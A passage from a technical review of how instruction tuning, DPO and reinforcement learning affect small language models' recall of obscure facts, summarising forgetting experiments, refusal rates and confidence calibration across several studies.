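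The changes in behavior were often larger than the changes in knowledge. In one test, the researchers cut the question off the end of a long prompt and checked whether the model still attempted a response. After instruction tuning on legal data, the Gemma models attempted a response 55 percent less often and the Llama models 17.5 percent less often, because they had become more likely to refuse. Replies also became more than a third shorter in both families. Changes like these would appear as lost knowledge on a factual benchmark that counts a refusal or an incomplete reply as wrong.

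### Why the results differ

The studies disagree about whether larger models lose less. Harmon and colleagues found that they usually do. Total losses fell from 8.5 to 6.7 percent between the smallest and largest Qwen 2.5 models, and from 13.0 to 8.4 percent in the Coder variants, though the "knowledge" and "culture" groups did not follow this trend. Harmon and colleagues also cite a study by Luo and colleagues in which forgetting increased with size between 1 and 7 billion parameters. Thede and colleagues found no consistent relationship. In their tests, smaller models lost more in mathematics and in citing the right source, but not in most other abilities.

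The lack of a consistent trend suggests that other differences between models matter more than size, at least between about 3 and 80 billion parameters.

One of those differences is how the developer tunes the model. Gemma 2 27B and Gemma 3 27B were tuned differently, and only Gemma 3 lost many areas. Harmon and colleagues similarly point out that many experiments on forgetting that report severe losses train a model on a sequence of narrow tasks, whereas developers tune on a broad mixture. In their own tests of models trained further for reasoning, those trained only on programming lost much more than most of those trained on varied subjects.

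Training on a broad mixture of examples does not guarantee that a model keeps its abilities. When Thede and colleagues replaced their legal examples with general ones from Tulu 3, a public collection, some abilities suffered less and others more. The starting model also matters. The same data and settings lowered the knowledge and skills scores of Gemma models by a tenth but barely changed those of Qwen models.

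The prompt can make a model seem to have forgotten facts when it hasn't, or it can hide a real loss. When Harmon and colleagues first used chat-style prompts to compare Qwen 2.5 with the Coder models made from it, the Coder models seemed to have forgotten a great deal. Many had wrapped their answers in code that the scoring software could not interpret. Most of the apparent forgetting disappeared when the prompt included a few worked examples. Khalil and Mourad, by contrast, found that changing the format recovered little of what Gemma 3 had lost.

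Differences in the kind of question asked probably explain much of the remaining disagreement. A question about area requires an exact figure, whereas a weakened memory of a fact may still be enough to answer a multiple-choice question. A tuned model could therefore lose a third of the areas its base version recalled and still show only small losses on MMLU. Nobody has given both kinds of test to the same pairs of base and tuned models, which would be a fairly easy way to check.

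### Popular and obscure subjects

The most direct evidence on whether tuning makes a model lose its rarer facts comes from *Head-to-Tail* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023). They wrote about 18,000 questions from public databases of films, books, academic research and general knowledge, and ranked the subjects by popularity, measured by, for example, votes on a film website or the number of facts recorded about a subject. The "head" consists of the best-known subjects, which together account for a third of all popularity. The "tail" consists of the least-known subjects, which account for the last third and include more than 99.9 percent of films. A typical tail question is who wrote a little-read book.

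The study tested 16 models, including four pairs in which one model is an instruction-tuned version of the other. Vicuna is a tuned version of Meta's LLaMA, and Falcon-Instruct of Falcon. Every model received the same prompt, which asked for a brief answer, or "unsure" if the model was not confident, and gave an example of each.

The first two columns of the table show the percentage of all questions that each version answered correctly. The last two show the percentage correct among only the questions it didn't decline, calculated from the published rates of right and wrong answers.

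| Pair | Head, all questions | Tail, all questions | Head, attempted only | Tail, attempted only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B → Vicuna 7B | 19.0 → 16.2 | 5.4 → 4.3 | 20.3 → 18.2 | 6.0 → 4.8 |
| LLaMA 13B → Vicuna 13B | 22.0 → 14.0 | 6.3 → 4.7 | 22.2 → 20.3 | 6.4 → 6.3 |
| Falcon 7B → Falcon-Instruct 7B | 14.5 → 11.5 | 4.8 → 3.4 | 21.2 → 17.0 | 7.2 → 5.7 |
| Falcon 40B → Falcon-Instruct 40B | 16.2 → 16.7 | 4.9 → 4.3 | 30.8 → 35.4 | 9.5 → 11.0 |

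All four tuned models answered fewer questions about obscure subjects correctly than their base versions. Accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 1.6 percentage points, but the base models had answered few of these questions correctly. The two 7-billion-parameter models lost 20 and 29 percent of their correct answers about obscure subjects, compared with 15 and 21 percent for popular ones. Falcon 40B lost 12 percent of its correct answers about obscure subjects and improved slightly on popular ones. LLaMA 13B lost a smaller share of its correct answers about obscure subjects (25 percent) than about popular ones (36 percent).

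Three of the four pairs lost a larger share of obscure facts than of popular ones, as the capacity and interference arguments both predict. But the evidence is thin, because the difference between the two shares is within two standard errors for every pair. That is a rough calculation, based on about 6,000 questions in each group and treating the answers as independent.

Sun and colleagues attribute the lower scores to caution, because the tuned models answered "unsure" more often. This explains much of the loss for the 13-billion-parameter pair. LLaMA 13B declined to answer 1 percent of all questions, and Vicuna 13B declined 28 percent. On the tail questions each version attempted, accuracy was almost the same, at 6.4 and 6.3 percent.

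Vicuna 13B also declined a larger share of questions about popular subjects (31 percent) than about obscure ones (25 percent), although it was much more likely to be able to answer the popular ones correctly. If it had declined only the questions it would have answered wrongly, its accuracy on the rest would have risen. This kind of training can reduce a model's correct answers without affecting the stored facts, and the lost answers need not be mainly about rare facts.

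The two smaller instruction-tuned models seem to have become worse at recalling obscure facts as well as more likely to decline questions, so refusals do not explain their losses. Vicuna 7B declined to answer 11 percent of tail questions, compared with 10 percent for LLaMA 7B, and was less accurate on those it attempted. Falcon-Instruct 7B declined 40 percent, compared with 33 percent for Falcon 7B, and its accuracy on the rest was about a fifth lower. These are the only pairs of small models in the study.

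Even so, a better prompt might have recovered some of those facts. In a separate test on ChatGPT, Sun and colleagues replaced one of the two examples in the prompt with one in the same form as the question. Correct answers rose from 29.4 to 38.3 percent for popular subjects and from 9.5 to 15.4 percent for obscure ones. The gain on obscure subjects is several times larger than any tail loss in the table, and proportionally larger than the gain on popular subjects. ChatGPT also gave more wrong answers with the new example, so part of the improvement probably came from guessing more often.

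Developers have changed their tuning methods greatly since these models came out, so the results may not apply to newer ones. Khalil and Mourad tested more recent pairs, but they included no small models and did not rank their places by popularity. Repeating the Head-to-Tail comparison on both versions of Gemma 3 4B, with and without "unsure" as an option, would show whether a current small model loses more of its obscure facts, and how much of any loss is only reluctance to answer.

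## Which features of supervised fine-tuning damage stored facts

Comparisons of released models do not show which part of fine-tuning makes a model lose facts. In 2023 John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and several others suggested that training a model to state facts it does not know teaches it to make things up. Most of the controlled experiments on which part is responsible start from this suspicion.

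### Tuning on facts the model does not know

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this on PaLM 2-S, a Google base model with an unpublished parameter count. They first sorted questions generated from Wikidata by how well the model could answer them. To do this, they put each question into ten prompts with different worked examples, and collected the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples for each prompt.

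| Category | Answers before tuning | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Most probable answer right with all ten prompts | 24% |
| Maybe known | Most probable answer right with some prompts | 23% |
| Weakly known | Most probable answer never right, but at least one sample right | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | 36% |

They then tuned the model on training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The test questions were about other facts, so the model could answer them only from what it had learned in pretraining.

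The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Test accuracy usually peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. Deleting the unknown facts from the training set hardly changed accuracy at that point, so they had not yet done harm. After 50 passes the model had learned all the facts, and accuracy had fallen most where the share of unknown facts was highest. When the training set contained only known facts, 50 passes did little damage, so training for longer was not enough by itself to cause the loss.

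A simple formula fits the results closely:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × *K* − 8.3 × *U*

Here *K* is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned, and *U* is the same share for unknown facts. If half the set is known and half is unknown, a model should score about 40.6 percent when it has learned only the known half and 36.4 percent once it has learned both.

Kaplan and colleagues adapted this experiment to smaller models and used a cleaner measure of forgetting. They trained on 8,000 highly known facts, which teach the question format, and 8,000 unknown ones, then tested on other highly known facts that were not in the training data. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 reached 93 percent accuracy on these held-out facts within one or two passes through the training data, as it learned the format. Accuracy then fell to 78 percent while the model learned the unknown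 facts, and stopped falling once it had learned them. A copy trained only on the known facts finished at 96 percent.

Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B showed the same pattern, finishing at 85 or 86 percent when the fine-tuning data included the unknown facts and 95 to 97 percent when it did not. The gap was about 11 points, compared with 18 for the smaller model. This is only rough evidence that smaller models lose more, because each model had its own set of highly known facts.

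In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) tuned five Llama models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on facts about places. They report that models tuned on 1,920 examples scored up to 14 percent worse than models tuned on 240. That figure overstates the effect of quantity because it compares 1,920 unknown facts with 240 moderately well-known ones, so it also reflects unfamiliarity. When both sets consisted of unknown facts, Llama 3 8B scored 8.9 points lower with the larger set.

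In another set of runs on Llama 3 8B, going from 240 to 1,920 examples lowered the score by 5.5 points when the model barely knew the facts and by 0.5 points when it knew them moderately well, but raised it by 1.3 points when it knew them very well. All these figures compare one tuned model with another. Ye and colleagues give no score for the base model in the same format, so the experiment does not show how much knowledge the base model lost in tuning.

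### Facts the model barely knows

None of these experiments counted how often a fact appears in pretraining text. The nearest substitute for rarity is how reliably the model recalls the fact, since a fact that it learned from few documents will often come out with some prompts and not others. Kaplan and colleagues left such facts out of their main results but give approximate accuracies for them in an appendix, again for the 1.5-billion-parameter model:

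| Held-out facts | Before tuning | Tuned on known and unknown facts | Tuned on highly known facts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 93% | 80% | 95% |
| Maybe known | 64% | 43% | 60% |
| Weakly known | 15–17% | 14% | 4–5% |

After learning new facts, the model lost a seventh of its correct answers on highly known facts and a third on maybe known facts. The two larger models also lost more on maybe known facts, 18 or 19 points compared with 11 or 12 on highly known ones. This agrees with the prediction that facts with the smallest margin over a wrong answer are lost first.

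By contrast, training that included unknown facts hardly affected the weakly known facts, while training on highly known facts alone removed about 70 percent of the correct answers about them. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that training only on easy questions adapts retrieval to strongly stored facts and makes weakly stored ones harder to retrieve. The weakly known group contains fewer than 200 questions, however. Three of the four question types ask for a country or a language, which a model can sometimes guess, and a model trained on more varied answers may simply guess more widely.

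Other results support this, though. After Gekhman and colleagues tuned PaLM 2-S on only highly known facts, it correctly answered 9 percent of the weakly known test questions, compared with 14 percent after tuning on a natural mixture of all four categories. Ye and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on barely known facts about topics absent from the training set. The model correctly answered 16 percent after tuning on unknown facts, 18 percent after tuning on the best-known facts and 25 percent after tuning on moderately known ones. For the facts most like rare ones, the best training examples seem to be those the model can recall with some difficulty. A developer who kept only examples the model already knows perfectly would protect its strong knowledge but might lose more of its weak knowledge.

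In these tests, well-known facts can also suffer more damage than weakly known ones. When Gekhman and colleagues trained a model only on unknown facts for 50 passes, accuracy fell from 96 to 56 percent on highly known facts and from 53 to 37 percent on those the model maybe knew, a smaller drop even in proportion to the starting accuracy. This training setup is extreme, but the result shows that high starting accuracy does not guarantee that facts will be retained.

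### A habit of guessing, or interference

In their main comparison, Kaplan and colleagues found that fine-tuning on invented places with realistic names damaged stored facts far more than fine-tuning on random identifiers. This suggests that interference is a likelier cause of the damage than limited capacity or a learned habit of answering without knowing.

They then tested whether the loss depends on resemblance between the subjects or between the answers. Each invented place had originally been paired with a real country, so they repeated the test with invented country names and with random codes as the answers. Realistic place names caused a loss of 38 to 41 points regardless of the type of answer, while random identifiers in place of those names caused a loss of 4 points. How much the model forgets about real cities such as Milan therefore depends little on what it learns about invented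 ones such as Bergadena.

Gekhman and colleagues leaned toward a habit of guessing as the explanation, because the harm spread to kinds of question absent from training. For example, learning the locations of unfamiliar places made the model worse at naming the founders of companies. But the harm was much weaker on new kinds of question, where the coefficient for unknown facts was −3.0, compared with −8.3 on the kinds in the training set. A general habit of guessing should spread more evenly, although training on known facts also helped less with the new kinds of question. Guessing may well contribute, but in the experiment with random identifiers it contributed at most a few points.

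Kaplan and colleagues' tests of self-distillation show more precisely where the interference happens. The self-distillation penalty compares the model's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary with those of a copy frozen after one pass over known facts. It uses only the questions and answers already in the training set, so the developer does not need any of the old facts. Limiting the comparison to the 76 tokens that the frozen copy considered most likely at each position, about 0.05 percent of the vocabulary, worked as well as the full version and reduced the loss of old facts from about 10 points to 3. With 76 tokens drawn at random, the loss stayed near 10 points. Preserving the relative probabilities of the plausible answers evidently protects the old facts.

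Using a copy of the model frozen before any tuning gave the worst results, probably because the copy had not learned the question format and made it harder for the model to learn. A stronger penalty preserved more old facts but made the model much slower to learn new ones.

Ye and colleagues reversed some of the damage more crudely, by taking tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and resetting the weights that had changed most to their original values. Over 70 percent of the total change was in 1 percent of the weights, and over 90 percent was in a fifth of them. Resetting that fifth raised the accuracy of the model tuned on 1,920 unknown facts from 45.0 to 54.8 percent, and resetting two-fifths raised it to 55.4. The model tuned on the best-known facts gained at most 3.4 points. Accuracy on the training examples also improved, so much of the change had not helped the model learn them. Resetting three-fifths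 of the weights reduced every model's accuracy to below 4 percent.

The recovery of facts after weights were reset shows that a model of the same size could hold them and still do what the tuning had taught it, so lack of capacity is a poor explanation for their loss. It does not prove that the facts had survived in the tuned model, because resetting weights puts old information back.

### When a small model really is full

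The best evidence that displacement can happen comes from *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained two 6-million-parameter models on mostly English text, one on 20 tokens per parameter and the other on about 17,000, and then trained both on Spanish. To try to preserve the models' English, they used a penalty like the one in self-distillation, applied to text each model had generated itself. The lightly trained model improved in Spanish without getting worse at English, but the heavily trained one could improve in Spanish only by getting worse at English, however the researchers set the penalty.

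In a wider set of tests, small or heavily trained models under a strong penalty did not reach the Spanish target within 100 passes. Under a weak penalty they all reached it, but with severe forgetting. Larger models trained to the same starting loss forgot less. The capacity argument predicts this pattern, and these results make it harder to dismiss than those of Kaplan and colleagues alone would. Makers of small models train them for a very long time, in some cases on as many as 60,000 tokens per parameter.

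But most small models in use are more than a hundred times larger than 6 million parameters, and a second language contains far more information than a set of polite answers. Marek and colleagues measured how well the models predicted text and did not test individual facts. When they taught Meta's instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 1B to write Verilog, a hardware description language, from about 200,000 examples, the penalty almost eliminated forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge. That model had room for both the new skill and the knowledge tested, but the tests cover widely taught material, not obscure facts.

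### Keeping unfamiliar facts out of the training answers

If learning unfamiliar facts causes the damage, a developer can stop training before the model learns them or remove them from the training data. Removing them is easy with a list of factual questions and much harder with ordinary instruction data, where a single answer may contain a dozen facts. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for this called Recall Rewrite. A second language model breaks each training answer into separate claims and writes five questions about each factual claim. The base model answers every question twice. A claim counts as known if at least two of the five questions produce an answer that supports it and no more than two produce one that contradicts it. The second model then rewrites the training answer without the unknown claims, or turns it into a refusal if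 too little is left.

They applied the method to 3,468 exchanges from Open Assistant, a public set of conversations written by volunteers. Qwen3 4B had stored 79 percent of the factual claims in these exchanges. They fine-tuned one copy of its base version on the original answers and another on the rewritten answers, then had each copy write short biographies of 500 people with Wikipedia pages and descriptions of 500 other subjects.

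| Qwen3 4B tuned on | Biographies: claims that were correct | Biographies: number of correct claims | Biographies refused | Other subjects: claims that were correct | Other subjects: number of correct claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 36.0% | 5,061 | 4 | 76.6% | 8,059 |
| Rewritten answers | 56.2% | 2,561 | 252 | 84.2% | 6,157 |

The rewritten data made the model more accurate but much less informative. It refused to write half of the biographies and stated only half as many correct facts in total. The biographies it did write had about ten correct facts per person, the same as the other copy's, while wrong claims fell from about 18 per person to about 8. These were probably the better-known people, which makes the comparison favor the model trained on rewritten data. Most refusals concerned people about whom the other copy had made things up, but the model also refused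 some questions about well-known subjects. Its average on four tests of general ability was 0.9 points lower.

Becker and colleagues also varied the share of known claims in the fine-tuning data while keeping the numbers of refusals and other answers fixed. The share of correct claims in the biographies was 51.8 percent after training on known claims only, 39.5 percent with half known and half unknown, and 39.1 percent with unknown claims only. Nearly all the improvement came from removing the last half of the unknown claims, and most of it coincided with a rise in the tuned model's refusals from 13 to 214. The experiment is therefore better evidence about when a tuned model answers than about which facts it has kept.

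Gekhman and colleagues had tried a simpler method, keeping the unknown questions but changing their answers to "I don't know". These questions made up half the training set. The tuned model attempted 59 percent of the test questions and got 62 percent of those right, and longer training did not lower that accuracy. A model trained on the original answers attempted every question and got at most 43 percent right. The model that learned to decline therefore answered about 36 percent of all the test questions correctly, so it made far fewer mistakes but also gave fewer correct answers.

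### Restricting which weights change

Kaplan and colleagues compared several methods of protecting old facts in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. All the methods used the same known and unknown facts, except the one in the last row, which left out the unknown facts.

| Training method | New facts learned | Held-out facts still right |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly | 90.9% | 80.4% |
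| Penalty for moving away from the earlier weights | 94.9% | 80.9% |
| The same, concentrated on weights judged important | 94.8% | 82.6% |
| LoRA | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Updating only the attention layers | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, known facts only | – | 95.8% |

Attention layers move information between positions in the text, while the feed-forward layers, which make up most of the rest of the network, seem to store more of the facts. Updating only the feed-forward layers gave nearly the same result as ordinary fine-tuning. Updating only the attention layers preserved the old facts because the model learned almost none of the new ones. Across all the parts of the network that the researchers tried, the more new facts the model learned, the more old facts it lost. In the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, training all of the attention layers'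 components still taught the model enough to cause forgetting, so the researchers had to train only one of those components to preserve the old facts.

Not learning new facts is an advantage when tuning is meant to change only behavior. On the Alpaca instruction data, a model tuned only in its attention layers answered 86.0 percent of factual questions correctly, compared with 79.5 percent after ordinary tuning. However, evaluators preferred its replies less often (47.2 percent of the time, compared with 50.5). The factual test had just 229 questions, all highly known to the base model. After ordinary tuning, the model answered about six fewer questions correctly than before tuning, which could be chance. It answered 17 fewer than at its peak, which came after the third of five passes, so stopping there would have avoided the loss in this case.

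LoRA is generally thought to learn less and forget less than full fine-tuning. In the comparison above, it reduced forgetting by about five points without learning fewer new facts. But when Marek and colleagues continued training a 205-million-parameter model on mathematical text, LoRA learned less and forgot more. They used the same low learning rate for every method, though, and LoRA usually needs a higher one.

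Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?*, tested how well inserted facts survive tuning. They used model editing, a technique that changes selected weights to add or correct a fact, and then tuned the models on 170,000 commonsense questions. With 100 edits made by one popular method, the success rates were:

| Model | Before tuning | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
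|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) | 80% | 58% | 81% |
| GPT-J (6 billion) | 99% | 89% | 98% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 86% | 76% | 23% |

LoRA protected the edits in Llama 2 but did more harm than full fine-tuning in the other two models. Edited facts occupy a few layers and may be easier to lose than facts learned in pretraining, so the percentages should not carry over to pretrained facts. But updating fewer weights does not guarantee that a model keeps more facts.

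### Learning rate

Under the interference account, higher learning rates should cause more forgetting. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) argue that much of the forgetting in earlier studies came from choosing the settings that scored best on the new task. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B to call software tools using two sets of settings. With the lower learning rate and smaller batches, the model scored 1.0 point lower on the new task but 9.3 points higher on a set of earlier abilities. For Llama 3.1 8B trained on MMLU questions, gentler settings produced larger gains than those used in an earlier study, with essentially no loss elsewhere.

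A low learning rate helps preserve a model's abilities even when the model learns the training data equally well. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) compares models tuned on instructions to the same training loss, and those trained at higher rates did worse on six tests of general ability. Marek and colleagues found that halving the rate roughly doubles the number of steps a model needs, and that below a certain point lower rates stop helping. A model trained at a low rate for a limited number of steps may therefore not finish learning, which may explain why *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) reports that a fixed low rate severely hurts performance on the new task. Joshi and colleagues used small batches partly to fit in more steps.

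These studies mostly measured general abilities, and factual recall can respond differently. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) trained Gemma 3 1B further on new documents at nine learning rates between 0.000001 and 0.0003. Accuracy on questions about news events peaked near 0.00003 and collapsed at higher rates, while scores on general tests were still rising at 0.0003. The study used continued pretraining rather than instruction tuning, but it shows a risk for small models, since a developer who chose the learning rate by general benchmarks would have picked one that ruined recall of specific events.

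A low learning rate is not enough to protect stored facts either. Ye and colleagues used a rate of 0.00001 and a single pass through the data, and Llama 3 8B still lost 8.9 points when they raised the number of unknown facts from 240 to 1,920.

### Replay, and damage to the form of an answer

Replay requires earlier training material, and few developers publish their pretraining data, but a model can generate a substitute. When Marek and colleagues gave the tuned Llama 3.2 1B only the marker that opens a document, it produced text resembling its pretraining data, including a medical abstract, a fairy tale and some Python code. Holding the model to its earlier predictions on this text almost eliminated forgetting in the Verilog experiment. Training it in the ordinary way on another developer's pretraining text made forgetting worse, possibly because this gave the model a second unfamiliar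 body of text to learn. Replay also reduces the damage from high learning rates. Marek and colleagues found this in their 6-million-parameter models, and *GeRe* (2025) reports that a method based on replaying general text kept MMLU scores fairly high even at much higher rates.

*InstructReplay* (Shi, Kou and Zhou, 2026) found that what replay protects depends on what the developer replays. In that study, most of the damage from factual tuning was to abilities other than factual knowledge. The researchers trained three instruction-tuned models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, each on 9,600 questions and answers from recent biomedical articles or engineering documents. Scores on four tests that require a written answer fell by an average of 35 points, while scores on MMLU, which did not require the models to write anything, fell by 0.4 points.

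The training answers were short, about 30 tokens each, and the models learned to be brief. Their typical reply to a test of instruction following shrank from 190 words to 20. When asked for an all-lowercase letter to a friend encouraging them to vote, SmolLM3-3B wrote a single sentence with a capital letter. On a set of reasoning problems, the scoring program could not extract an answer from 45 percent of replies, up from 6 percent.

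Shi and colleagues then constrained the models to keep their earlier predictions on different kinds of text. The table gives averages over the three models and two subjects, in percentage points.

| Text used to preserve earlier predictions | New facts learned | Change in instruction following | Change in MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2 | −44.9 | −0.4 |
| Answers to the new factual questions | 14.0 | −43.3 | +0.1 |
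| Text generated without a request | 15.6 | −14.2 | −0.8 |
| The model's own answers to general instructions | 15.5 | −2.6 | −1.3 |

Replaying the models' own answers to general instructions preserved their behavior almost completely but did not help their MMLU scores. Replaying others' answers to the same instructions was riskier: SmolLM3-3B lost 18 points on MMLU in one subject and 12 in the other. LoRA without replay roughly halved the average loss over all five tests, but the models learned only a third as many new facts.

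The second row of the table resembles self-distillation, because it applies the penalty to the new training examples. Kaplan and colleagues found that self-distillation preserved facts of the same kind as those in training, but here the penalty barely helped with instruction following. The two results are not strictly comparable, because the strength of the penalty and other settings differed, but both are consistent with the idea that a penalty protects mainly what resembles the text it is applied to. This is a problem for rare facts, because neither a sample of a model's own text nor a set of general instructions is likely to mention many of them. Shi and colleagues did not test whether any of these treatments preserved the obscure facts their models had known beforehand.

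## What preference tuning and reinforcement learning do to rare facts

After instruction tuning, most developers train a model further with DPO, reinforcement learning or both. Several studies report that models state more falsehoods after these stages. A model may do so because it recalls fewer facts, because it gives wrong answers with more confidence, or because it writes longer answers, which contain more claims and therefore more errors. Only a drop in recall would mean the model had lost access to its knowledge.

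### How the DPO loss works

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived the DPO loss, which for a single pair of answers is:

loss = −log σ(*β* × *m*)

*m* = log [*p*(preferred) / *p*_ref(preferred)] − log [*p*(rejected) / *p*_ref(rejected)]

Here *p* is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and *p*_ref is the probability from a frozen reference copy, normally the instruction-tuned model that DPO starts from. Each logarithm is positive if training has made that answer more probable and negative if training has made it less probable, so *m* measures how much the preferred answer has gained relative to the rejected one. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)) converts its input to a number between 0 and 1. The constant *β* controls how far the model drifts from the reference copy. When *β* is large, a small positive *m* is enough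 to make the loss small, so training does less to increase *m* further.

Suppose *β* is 0.1. Before training, *m* is 0, so σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, *m* becomes log 2 + log 2 = 1.386, and the loss falls to 0.626. If training instead makes the preferred answer half as probable and the rejected one an eighth as probable, *m* is −0.693 + 2.079 = 1.386, and the loss is the same. The loss can therefore fall while both answers become less probable, even if the preferred answer contains a correct fact.

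The loss covers only the two answers in each training pair. If no pair mentions Lake Vygozero, the probability of its correct area can rise or fall without changing the loss, and any such change would be due to interference. The reference copy does not protect that fact directly, because the loss compares the two copies only on answers in the training pairs. It also does not help restore a fact that instruction tuning has already removed, since the reference copy has lost it too.

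DPO may also be a poor way to correct mistakes. *FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that DPO seldom fixes pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order before training, although the loss gives those pairs the most weight. A model that favors a wrong date over the right one may therefore still favor it after training on a pair that includes both.

### Recall at each stage of Tülu 3

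The most direct evidence on recall comes from Tülu 3, a family of models built on Meta's Llama 3.1 base models. Its developers released the intermediate versions, and Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, give the percentage of PopQA questions that each version answered correctly:

| Parameters | After instruction tuning | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 29.3 | 29.3 | 29.1 |
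| 70 billion | 48.6 | 46.3 | 46.5 |
| 405 billion | 55.7 | 55.4 | 55.5 |

Neither DPO nor RLVR measurably changed the PopQA score of the 8-billion-parameter model, the only small one. Over the same two stages, its behavior changed a great deal: its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat quality, rose from 12 to 35 percent, and its GSM8K score rose from 76 to 88 percent. This is good evidence that preference tuning and reinforcement learning need not reduce recall, although an overall PopQA score could conceal a small loss on the most obscure subjects.

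The 70-billion-parameter model lost 2.3 points on PopQA during DPO, or about a twentieth of its correct answers. If the test included all of PopQA's roughly 14,000 questions, that loss is too large to be chance. But the model's score on DROP, a reading test that supplies the relevant facts in a passage, fell by 3.1 points at the same stage. DPO may therefore have changed how the model words its answers more than what it remembers.

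Wording has a large effect on these scores. Lambert and colleagues warn that many of the lowest scores come from models that failed to follow the format of the worked examples. Meta's own tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 20.2 on PopQA, about nine points below Tülu 3, although both started from the same base model. Nvidia's Nemotron 70B scored ten points lower than the Llama model it was made from, but beat it on Li's benchmark of obscure facts. Some of these gaps may be real losses of knowledge, but we can't tell which from the scores alone.

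The Tülu 3 results do not include the base models, so they do not show how much instruction tuning reduced recall. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) compares Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B before and after DPO, and PopQA scores rose by 0.2 to 1.0 points. Two independent sets of results therefore show that DPO leaves recall about the same in models of this size.

### Longer answers and more errors

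*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024), an early study of factual errors in preference tuning, shows how a model can make more mistakes while recalling more facts. Lin, Gao and colleagues tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers. They then had the tuned model score how well its own answers followed instructions, and used the scores to make preference pairs for DPO. To test accuracy, they asked each version for biographies of 183 people and checked every claim. The last row of the table shows results for a method they designed to reduce errors.

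| Version of Llama 2 70B | Right claims per biography | Wrong claims per biography | Average share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, given five example biographies | 15.3 | 13.5 | 53.1% |
| Instruction-tuned | 21.1 | 26.8 | 44.7% |
| Instruction-tuned, then DPO | 24.6 | 35.0 | 42.3% |
| Both stages adjusted for accuracy | 25.9 | 28.5 | 47.9% |

DPO made the biographies 22 percent longer. They gained 3.5 correct claims and 8.2 wrong ones, so only 30 percent of the added claims were correct. The model seems to have kept writing after using up most of what it knew about a person. On 141 other requests that call for factual knowledge, DPO added 6.9 correct claims per answer and only one wrong one, so longer answers are not always less accurate.

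To reduce errors, Lin and colleagues changed the training data for factual requests. In instruction tuning, they replaced the human-written answers with the base model's own. In DPO, they added pairs in which the preferred answer had the larger share of claims that a checking program could confirm. The resulting model wrote less about people it knew little about. When asked about Marianne McAndrew, whom few texts mention, the ordinary DPO model gave a detailed biography with many errors, while the adjusted model gave a short one. An automated judge preferred the adjusted model's replies to general requests 51 percent of the time, so the extra accuracy did not make it less helpful.

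In a smaller experiment, Lin and colleagues tuned Llama 2 7B with DPO, using biographies written with the help of a search system as the preferred answers and the model's own biographies as the rejected ones. Correct claims fell from 13.5 to 12.7 per biography, and wrong claims rose from 23.7 to 34.9. When the model wrote both answers and the more accurate one was preferred, the tuned model made 15.4 correct claims and 20.7 wrong ones. As in supervised fine-tuning, training a model toward facts it does not know makes it less accurate, even when those facts are true.

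More recent models do not necessarily become less accurate in the later stages. Becker and colleagues gave the released versions of OLMo 3 7B the same two writing tasks as their own models:

| OLMo 3 7B after | Biographies: right claims | Biographies: share right | Biographies refused | Other subjects: right claims | Other subjects: share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | 4,638 | 30.7% | 9 | 6,939 | 77.9% |
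| DPO | 5,230 | 45.7% | 200 | 7,566 | 76.6% |
| RLVR | 4,860 | 51.8% | 229 | 7,235 | 78.5% |

After DPO, the model refused to write 200 of the 500 biographies but still made more correct claims in total. The number of wrong claims, calculated from these figures, fell from about 10,500 to 6,200, and then to 4,500 after RLVR. The model probably refused mostly when it knew little about the person, which would raise its accuracy on the remaining biographies without any improvement in recall. FActScore, a commonly used accuracy score, exaggerates the improvement further, rising from 34.7 to 72.4, because it counts every refusal as completely accurate.

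On the other subjects, where refusals were rare, the pattern was more like the one in Llama 2. DPO increased right claims by 9 percent and wrong ones by about 17 percent, and RLVR returned wrong claims to roughly their earlier number. Neither task shows that the later stages made OLMo 3 forget facts, though the refusals could hide a small loss on obscure people.

### Confidence in wrong answers

Software can use a model's probabilities to flag answers that are probably wrong, but only if the model gives its wrong answers lower probabilities than its right ones. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, found that tuning weakens this signal. They asked models 22,267 questions from PopQA and TriviaQA and counted an answer as confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 95 percent. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B through the stages of Tülu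 3. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Version | Confident and wrong, share of all questions | Confident and right, share of all questions | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.28% | 6.49% | 4% |
| After instruction tuning | 1.16% | 13.25% | 8% |
| After DPO | 2.79% | 21.29% | 12% |
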